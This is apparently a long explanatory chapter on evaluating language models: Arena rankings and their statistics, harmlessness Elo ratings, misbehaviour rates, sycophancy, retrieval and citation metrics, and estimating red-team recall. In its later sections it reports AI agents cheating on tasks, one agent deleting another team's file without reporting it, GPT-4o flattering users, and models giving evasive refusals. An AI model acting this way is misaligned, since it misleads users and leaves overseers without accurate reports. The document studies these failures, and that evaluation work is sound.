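Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, though that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment does show that a model's win rate can double while its knowledge stays about the same.

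The two sides disagree less about who receives Arena's data. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The paper's figure is 38.6%, counting both models with downloadable parameters and fully open-source models. Google and OpenAI together account for about 40%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also said that any developer may test several versions, that it would label retired models, and that it would mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

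### Two votes and first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV.

Upsets have an outsized effect on a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model should beat an opponent 95% of the time, a loss leaves it 0.95 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. A careless vote for a much weaker model can therefore count nearly twice as much as a careless vote in a close match.

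The finding undermines the claim that one model was the best but not the ratings as a whole, since the two leaders were already nearly tied. Chiang and colleagues had earlier proposed a ranking that allows for ties. It sets a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models too close to tell apart can share a rank. Much of the trouble arises because readers and marketing departments want a single winner.

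### Style and length

Voters may favor answers that are long or neatly formatted. A Bradley-Terry fit can include this preference as a separate term:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ · z)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is the logarithm of strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as in length, and γ is the effect of style on votes. The fit estimates β and γ together. If a model wins 64% of its votes against an opponent, a lead of 100 points, but its longer answers account for 60 of those points, its adjusted lead is 40 points.

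Zhao and colleagues use this formula on SciArena, and they also tell the models to write in plain text. By September 2024, Chatbot Arena had a style-controlled leaderboard too.

The adjustment treats length as irrelevant to quality, which is only partly true. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other left out, and the adjustment can then remove credit the model deserves. It also doesn't correct for errors that voters fail to notice, so a confident but false answer can still beat another of the same length and format.

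Length control had a large effect in the study by Xu and colleagues. The table shows the rank correlation of two ranking methods with Chatbot Arena.

| Method | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against one baseline | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| All chatbots play each other, with a Bradley-Terry fit | 0.854 | 0.964 |

Xu and colleagues found that replacing the single baseline with a full tournament improved agreement with Arena's style-controlled leaderboard, but controlling for length improved it much more. Some of that larger gain came from the choice of leaderboard, which also corrects for length. Two rankings that both correct for length should agree better than if only one did.

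### Judges that exaggerate differences

Kargi and Salinas tested whether model judges could reproduce Arena's ratings of 55 models, which are based on human votes. Eight judges each compared about 25,000 pairs of answers, and Kargi and Salinas fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts to calculate ratings. The judges' ratings had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ratings, but differed from them by 28 to 63 points on average. The judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low.

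The likely cause was that the fit used only wins, ties and losses. A judge's scores of 9 and 8 for two answers counted the same as scores of 8 and 2. Kargi and Salinas instead converted each difference in scores into a probability of winning, so that a narrow preference counted as only slightly better than a tie. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

The original judges would usually have been good enough for choosing the better of two models, but a poor basis for saying how much better it was, as when a company claims that its new model wins 70% of comparisons with the old one.

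### Arena in late 2026

LMArena's operators renamed the site Arena on January 28, 2026. At that time, it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Visitors still compare models' answers for free, but the operators also sell evaluations to AI developers and other companies. By June, these evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, its rules on private testing matter more than they did when it was a university project.

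In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company had expanded from measuring human preferences to measuring factuality and the abilities of AI agents, and had introduced an Alignment Index. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the new ranking covers actions nobody requested, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Because these are specific failures, they support conclusions about alignment more directly than votes for the better answer do.

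### What a fit does well

A Bradley-Terry fit improves on a simple win rate by accounting for the strength of opponents, so a model that wins half its comparisons against strong models gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak models. It can also rank models that were never compared directly, if they share opponents. Even Singh and colleagues accept that its estimates are well calibrated when its conditions hold, so that models win about as often as it predicts.

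Uneven pairing is also manageable. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, partly to collect more votes where the order is uncertain. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate. They calculate margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the margins describe the uncertainty of the best-fitting ratings but do not measure how well those ratings predict the result of any particular pairing.

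In Badanin's chess results, a fit to all 64,746 games rated Badanin's program at 2006, above Otter at 1972 and ChessLFM at 1969, which agrees with their head-to-head results. For all 16 public programs it played, the fitted ratings predict its score to within about five percentage points. This is an easier test than predicting new games, because the fit used those same games, but it suggests that one number can summarize a program's strength against a large and varied set of opponents quite well.

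The exception was Stockfish, against which the fitted ratings predict an even match but Badanin's program scored only 35%. For a particular pairing, the direct results between the two competitors are a better guide, because they require no assumption about transitivity. Chiang and colleagues also estimate these for chatbots.

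## Preference rankings as a measure of harmlessness

Developers have also used Elo ratings to measure safety. Raters compare answers from two models and pick the less harmful one, and the model that wins more often gets a higher harmlessness rating. This assumes that the higher-rated model does less harm, which is reasonable if harmful answers are common and raters judge only harm, but much less so otherwise.

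### Anthropic's harmlessness ratings

In April 2022, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published ratings of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues). Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's models. In one, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers converted the win rates into two Elo ratings per model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

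Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) used such ratings to test a new training method. In this method, a model, instead of people, judges which answers are less harmful by applying a short list of written principles. The ratings came from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models.

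Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. In their charts of progress during training, they set zero at the rating of the model from which the main phase of constitutional training began. A harmlessness rating above zero therefore meant that raters preferred the rated version to that starting model, which could itself give harmful answers.

### Evasive answers

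A model can avoid harm by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. Anthropic's earlier models often did this because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For the December tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, such as one that explained its objection.

The new instruction makes sense for a product, but it changed what the rating measured. The gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in April. The researchers suspected that the new instruction was the cause, although they had also hired workers from a different company.

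Both models' harmlessness ratings fell late in training, apparently for opposite reasons. According to Bai and colleagues, the helpful-only model had probably become more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax, while the other model had probably become more evasive. A falling rating alone therefore did not show whether a model was becoming more dangerous or more cautious.

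A second measure rated harmfulness on an absolute scale. In earlier experiments, workers had talked to one model at a time, tried to provoke harmful answers, and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training and the other became less harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated, because each worker may have graded differently.

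Evasiveness caused a clearer reversal the next year. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn good behavior from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The paper compared a model trained on that principle alone, one trained on the principle plus human judgments of helpfulness, and one trained with the usual constitutional method.

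Crowdworkers rated the first model, after 250 training steps, as harmless as the third. With more training it became less helpful, and its harmlessness rating also fell because the researchers had again told workers to penalize evasiveness. When asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, the model replied that it was there for basic informational tasks and that the user should consult human experts.

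On the absolute scale, this model was the least harmful of the three, and the conventionally trained model was the most harmful. Kundu and colleagues concluded that the two metrics measure different notions of harm and need not correlate. Penalizing evasion is defensible, since a vague reply can hurt someone who urgently needs medical advice, but these workers penalized it even when they considered both answers harmless. A lower rating therefore did not have to mean more harm.

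### Rare harm and common tastes

Even without such an instruction, raters' tastes can outweigh a large difference in safety. Suppose model X gives a harmful answer once in 100 and model Y once in 10,000, independently of each other. Raters always prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one and call every other comparison a tie. If x and y are the two models' rates of harmful answers, and a tie counts as half a win, then

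Y's score = x(1 − y) + ½ · [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] = ½ + (x − y)/2

The first term covers cases where only X's answer is harmful, and the second covers ties. Y's score is 50.495%, a lead of about 3.4 Elo points. Y is a hundred times less likely to give a harmful answer, but hardly anyone would notice such a small lead on a leaderboard.

Y's lead also says nothing about how often either model does harm, because the score depends only on the difference between the two rates.

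| X's harmful answers | Y's harmful answers | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 3.4 points |
| 1% | None | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 49.01% | 3.4 points |

Now suppose raters no longer call harmless pairs ties, and they prefer X's style in 55% of them. X then scores about 54.5% and leads by 31 points. If neither model ever gave a harmful answer, X would lead by 35 points, so its much higher rate of harm reduces its lead by only 4 points. X would still lead if raters preferred its style in just over 50.5% of harmless pairs.

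Collecting more votes would only make X's lead more certain. Even if raters ignored style and chose at random between harmless answers, an evaluation would need about 80,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting Y's advantage at the usual 5% significance level.

Anthropic's tests were more favorable than this because the crowdworkers were trying to provoke harm, which made harmful answers more common. If X gave harmful answers in 40% of such comparisons and Y in 4%, Y would lead by 131 points, counting pairs that harm didn't decide as ties. If voters instead chose X for its style in 55% of those pairs, the lead would fall only to about 108. Comparisons can therefore separate a model that often fails under attack from one that seldom does. They become less useful as models get safer, because fewer votes depend on harm.

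### Measuring how often models misbehave

Recent safety reports often describe specific kinds of misbehavior. In an Alignment Science Blog post on research from summer 2026, Anthropic describes the misaligned behavior it found when it tested models from six companies in simulations designed to reveal it. Other reports give the rate of a particular failure.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 as a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared storage area, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

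The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these rates held for a company's own work, the company could use them to decide whether even the better model was good enough. A ranking would not help with that decision, because it would show only the order of the models.

Rankings can also make large differences in rates look small. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, ten times as often as Astra. If raters compared one run from each model, preferred the one that didn't cheat, and called a tie when both or neither did, Astra would lead by only about 25 Elo points, or a score of 53.6%.

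A ranking always puts some model first, even if every model misbehaves. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but a ranking would still have put one of them first.

Rates have limitations too. Gray Swan averages over its 25 scenarios, so an overall rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see a cheating rate far above 0.8%.

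The count also depends on how well the testers detect cheating. The UK's AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it used a language model to look for cheating in records of the tested models' actions. Because this monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

Rare failures also take many trials to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 300 prompts for model X in the earlier example and about 30,000 for model Y. If Y produced no failures in 1,000 prompts, the tester could be highly confident that its failure rate was lower than X's, but could not conclude that Y was harmless.

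### Raters who become harder to please

Another problem with rates based on people's opinions is that people can change their minds about what is acceptable. Votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can either pick a winner or vote that both answers are bad, show this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

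The study describes each vote using the quality that the voter sees in the two answers, q₁ and q₂, and the lowest quality that the voter will accept, r. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q₁, q₂) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although the first answer is still better.

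The table shows how votes on the same pairs of models changed, in percentage points per month.

| Result | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share when one answer wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers more often in 2024 than in the earlier year, but those who picked a winner chose the stronger model just as often. Across 14 pairs of models that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

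The ranking was less steady in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. The stronger model's share of wins fell to 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering, so the evidence that relative judgments are stable comes mostly from 2024.

Changes in who voted cannot explain the whole rise in rejections. Among voters who returned over at least a month, "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Harder prompts may also have contributed, but rejections rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts. The data did not include the prompt text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws.

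These results support the usual argument for comparisons. Two raters can use a scale differently and still agree on an order. If one gives two answers 3 and 1 out of 5 and the other gives them 4 and 2, their grades differ, but both prefer the first answer. Raters using an absolute scale can also become more lenient over time. The study cites an online labor market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

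Comparisons don't guarantee agreement, as the 63% figure from Anthropic shows, and they can still drift. In the April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps between some models than in an earlier experiment. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models selected words, but suggested that workers might also have come to expect more after using better models.

Even consistent comparisons cannot show whether any answer is acceptable. In the Arena study's ratings, a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie, with half a win for each model, so it has the same effect as a vote that both answers are equally excellent.

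The two kinds of judgment can also give different impressions of progress. Based on the ratings, an average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023. But the share of all votes that rejected both answers changed little, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

Evaluators can correct much of the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the test. For each of 18 models, the researchers estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They also suggest asking voters two questions, which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. For harmlessness, the second question would have to ask specifically about harm, because "both are bad" can also mean the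 answers were dull or wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both kinds of judgment fail if raters like the behavior that evaluators should worry about. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

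OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The results suggested that users liked the new version, and the company's other tests of behavior generally looked good.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it specifically. The company chose the positive user data over the testers' impressions and released the update.

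The user data may have correctly shown that people preferred the new answers when they saw them, but it was a mistake to treat that preference as evidence that the model was good for them. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up, then regret the decision months later. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

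The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It also suspected changes to the model's memory and training data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Because users' approval was both a reward in training and a test before release, the test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

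Anthropic's researchers saw a related weakness in preference rankings in 2022. They had told crowdworkers that lying was not helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. A model trained to predict the workers' choices also scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

User feedback was still useful after OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. The company monitored it, among other signals, over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests looked good. Outside evaluators now also measure sycophancy directly. Gray Swan reports a sycophancy figure of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

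## Precision, recall and ranking scores from search

Users' approval is weak evidence that an answer is good because they may not notice errors or omissions. Search researchers have a similar problem because users see only the documents that the system found. They solved it by deciding in advance which documents a system should find.

### Cranfield and TREC

In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared indexing methods at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. The test collection had 1,400 papers, mostly on aerodynamics, and just over 200 questions from researchers, who also judged which papers were relevant. He tested every method on the same papers and questions, so any difference in precision or recall had to come from the method.

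NIST began applying this design to far larger collections in 1992. At its yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on a shared collection and NIST's assessors judge the results. Since 2024, part of TREC has covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which systems received 105 requests, each several sentences long, and wrote answers of up to 400 words with citations.

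### F1 and nDCG

A system can get perfect recall by returning every document, and it can often get high precision by returning only its safest match. The F1 score discourages both tricks by taking the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a search returns only one document, which is relevant, and misses 49 other relevant ones. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 2%. The ordinary average of the two is 51%, but F1 is 3.9%.

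F1 does not count the documents a system correctly leaves out. This makes sense in search, where almost the whole collection is irrelevant to any given query and even a useless system leaves most of it out.

F1 also ignores order, which matters to someone reading down a list of results. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes order into account. Assessors grade each document's relevance, and the score divides each grade by a discount that grows with the document's position i:

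DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Suppose two documents are relevant to a query, one with a grade of 3 and the other with a grade of 2. A system ranks the grade-2 document first, an irrelevant document second and the grade-3 document third.

| Position | Discount | Grade in the system's order | Grade ÷ discount | Grade in the best order | Grade ÷ discount |
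|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 4.262 |

The nDCG is 3.5/4.262, or 0.82. Swapping the first and third documents would raise it to 0.94.

Using these scores on language models assumes that the reader starts at the top and skips whatever is irrelevant, that documents without a label are irrelevant, and that the test has roughly the same mix of cases as real use.

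### Readers that cannot skip

A person can stop reading after finding the answer, but a RAG system usually puts a fixed number of passages into the prompt, and the language model processes all of them. In the example above, swapping two documents changes nDCG, but the model still receives the same three texts. nDCG also gives an irrelevant document a zero whether it is off topic or contains a plausible wrong answer.

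Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, measured how much irrelevant passages differ in distracting a model. They gave a model a question and a single passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to abstain if the answer was missing. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway. They then combined one relevant passage with four irrelevant ones, either all weak distractors (an effect below 0.2) or all strong ones (above 0.8).

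| Model | Correct answers, weak distractors | Correct answers, strong distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Standard search metrics would give both sets of passages the same score. Improving the search engine may not help. Trappolini and colleagues cite a study in which the irrelevant passages returned by stronger search systems did more harm than those returned by weaker ones.

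They propose a score that subtracts for distraction. Each passage has a utility u, which is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. The sign is positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it is not. For k passages, the score is

σ[(sum of positive utilities)/k + ⅓ · (sum of negative utilities)/k]

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To test it, Trappolini and colleagues gave models ten different sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and checked how well each metric reproduced that order. The table averages the rank correlations over six models and five question sets.

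| Metric | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Their utility score | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| eRAG, a passage score based on ROUGE-L | 0.18 |

The utility score beats nDCG by about 18% on average, so the paper's headline figure of "up to 36%" is not typical. Precision ignores order, yet it also did better than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and question set. A version of the utility score that gave each position its own weight did no better than the simple one. Passage order therefore seems to have little effect on these models, though the researchers drew the passages at random from the top 25 results, so their order may have carried less information than in a real ranking.

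The test also favored all the relevance-based metrics. Half of the passage sets contained nothing relevant, and an answer could count as correct only if a relevant passage was present.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, found a weaker relationship. On five sets of factual questions, nDCG generally correlated weakly with answer quality, and the correlation was sometimes negative when the model received five passages. But they measured answer quality by word overlap with a reference answer, and the faults of that measure could have weakened the correlation.

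One proposed method chooses passages by how much each one reduces the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. Compared with using the search results directly, this improved average answer scores by 12% to 20% and cut the length of the final prompt by more than three-quarters. But a passage that firmly states a falsehood can also make a model more certain, so the method may not protect against misleading sources. In a fact-checking test, *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) reports that raising the number of retrieved documents from one to five increased the share of claims with at least one misleading document from 21.3% to 44.8%, and that accuracy fell.

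### Where search scores still predict good answers

Search metrics have done better at comparing whole systems. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 search systems with several programs that write answers from the results. It measured each answer's coverage of "nuggets", the pieces of information that a complete answer should contain. On the short questions from TREC's 2024 RAG track, a search system's average nDCG correlated with the coverage of the resulting answers at 0.51 to 0.91, depending on which program wrote them.

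For individual topics, the correlations were much lower and depended on the task. The table includes α-nDCG, a version of nDCG that gives less credit for information that a higher-ranked document already contains.

| Search metric | Short questions | Requests for a report |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, based on relevance | 0.29 to 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| α-nDCG, based on nuggets | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.56 |

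A single good document can often answer a short question, so finding relevant documents is nearly enough. A report has to cover many points, so ten relevant documents that make the same point do not help much. Search scores also mattered less for a program that looked for gaps in what it had found and searched again. Across whole systems, its coverage had a correlation of only 0.29 with the search score α-nDCG, apparently because the program could compensate for a weak search engine.

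These findings are compatible with those of Trappolini and colleagues. Like BLEU, nDCG can be useful for choosing between systems on average but a poor guide to the quality of a particular answer. In these text experiments, Samuel and colleagues measured only coverage, which does not fall when an answer adds a false statement to the required information.

### Citations

RAG systems cite sources partly so that readers can check their answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang adapted precision and recall to measure how well those citations support the answers. On average across four commercial systems, including Bing Chat, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision), and citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall).

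Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, use a version that gives half credit for partial support. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing. Then

precision = (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75

recall = (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5

Unnecessary citations lower precision, and missing ones lower recall. NIST's assessors judged 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, without seeing a model's rating. They found full support in 41% of the pairs, partial support in 25% and none in 35%. To save time, they checked only the first citation for each sentence, so a sentence could count as unsupported even if its second source supported it.

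These scores measure agreement with the source, and the source can be wrong. Thakur and colleagues treat the cited documents as the "ground truth". One of their examples is a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives the same ages for 2008, so "full support" is the correct label. But Swift didn't turn 19 until December 2008, after the relationship had ended.

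The mistake is harmless here, but an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated medical guideline would also get full marks. The same gap between faithfulness and factual correctness causes problems for hallucination labels. A true sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

Some evaluations of faithfulness also have little evidence behind them. Oliva and colleagues point out that RAGAS, a framework for scoring RAG systems automatically, was first validated with only two human annotators.

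An answer with good citations can still be incomplete. In the 2025 TREC results, assessors checked both what share of the vital nuggets each answer fully covered and how well its citations supported it. The table shows some of the entries.

| Entry | Vital nuggets covered | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 |
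| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The entry with the best citations was the least complete. Across the 20 entries with both scores, the correlation was about −0.14, so citation quality was almost no guide to completeness. The scores come from partly different sets of requests (22 for coverage and 17 for citations), but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. A system can earn excellent citation scores by staying close to its sources while leaving out most of what the user asked for.

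### Documents that nobody labeled

Recall requires knowing how many relevant documents exist. At Cranfield, people could look through the whole collection. Judging a million documents against each of 50 queries, at 30 seconds per judgment, would take one assessor nearly 48 years without a break.

TREC therefore uses pooling. The organizers merge the top results from the participating systems, often the first 100 from each, and assessors judge only those documents. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

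Justin Zobel tested this assumption in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). Zobel removed the relevant documents that only one system had contributed to the pool, then rescored that system as if it had not taken part. Scores usually changed little, so the comparisons between systems appeared reliable. But the recall figures were unreliable because many relevant documents had never been found. From the rate at which deeper pools turned up relevant documents, Zobel estimated that TREC had found at most 50% to 70% of all relevant documents.

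Pooling can still be unfair to a system that searches in a new way. Suppose such a system returns ten documents. Assessors have judged four relevant and two irrelevant, and the other four were never in the pool. The system's official precision is 40%, but its real precision could be anything from 40% to 80%.

In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004), Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees tested how missing relevance judgments affect search metrics by discarding more and more of TREC's judgments. The usual metrics became unreliable when many judgments were missing. Their alternative, bpref, uses only judged documents and measures how often a system ranks irrelevant ones above relevant ones. Its system rankings stayed more stable, but it gives a system no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody has judged.

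Incomplete judgments are still normal. In 2025, NIST's assessors had time to judge documents for only 22 of the 105 requests, and only from each group's three highest-priority runs. No system's first 100 results contained more than 23.5% of the known relevant passages. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that the nuggets came from documents judged at least related to the request, so an answer gets no credit for important information that appears only in other documents.

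A set of labeled chatbot conversations can have the same flaw. If reviewers looked only for known kinds of harm and everything else counts as harmless, a monitor that detects a new kind will appear to raise false alarms.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, show how badly people can misjudge recall. They studied an IBM search system that held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 information requests. Two paralegals turned these into searches and revised them until the lawyer who wrote the request was satisfied that they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

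To estimate actual recall, Blair and Maron chose parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents and drew random samples from them. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests used for the results, precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The recall figures are upper limits, because the parts that nobody sampled may also have contained relevant documents.

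The lawyers knew the case well, but they saw only the documents their searches returned. Most of those were relevant, so precision was high, and the lawyers had no sign that recall was low.

Much of the problem was vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but documents also called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who might have been to blame tended to use the milder words, so a search for "accident" was most likely to miss some of the most important evidence. In another case, the researchers found five names for one device before they ran out of time.

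Combining search terms made relevant documents even harder to find. For a search to find a document by a given word, the searcher has to think of the word and the document has to contain it. If each of these events has a probability of 0.7 and all are independent, a search that requires five words has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of finding a relevant document.

Earlier studies had reported good results for this kind of search, but on collections of fewer than 760 documents. Blair and Maron accept those results for small collections. Their own study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few people had checked whether the results held for large collections.

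### Failures that nobody has found

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems before other people find them. If they report 50 failures and all 50 are real, their precision is perfect. Their recall is 50 divided by the total number of failures, which nobody knows. Like the lawyers, they see only what their searches turn up, so they can't tell whether they have found nearly all of the failures or one in a thousand.

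Searching a model's logs for known warning signs has the same weakness. A model that deceives a user is unlikely to use the word "deceive", just as the people responsible for the accident avoided the word "accident".

Random sampling partly solves this problem when there is a definite set of records to sample from. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of a million conversations and reviewers confirm that 400 of them are harmful. The reviewers then read 10,000 of the other 998,000, chosen at random, and find four more. This suggests that the monitor missed about 400, so its recall is about 50%. But with only four cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to 79%. Reviewers could narrow it by reading a larger sample or by sampling more heavily from conversations that a second monitor rates as suspicious, as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

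Sampling also requires reviewers to recognize failures. The lawyers could do this. When Blair and Maron secretly gave them some documents twice, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent. Reviewers may be worse at recognizing subtle sabotage in a long program.

Red-teaming before release is harder to assess because there are no records of real use, and nobody can list all the prompts that people might try. A method from wildlife biology can give a rough estimate of the total number of failures. If one team finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 30 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12 = 100. Together, the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate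 too low. The method can therefore show that many failures remain, but a low estimate is weak evidence that few do.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even with complete and correct labels, a test can mislead if its mix of cases differs from real use. This often happens with safety classifiers, which flag harmful messages, because a convenient test set contains a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does.

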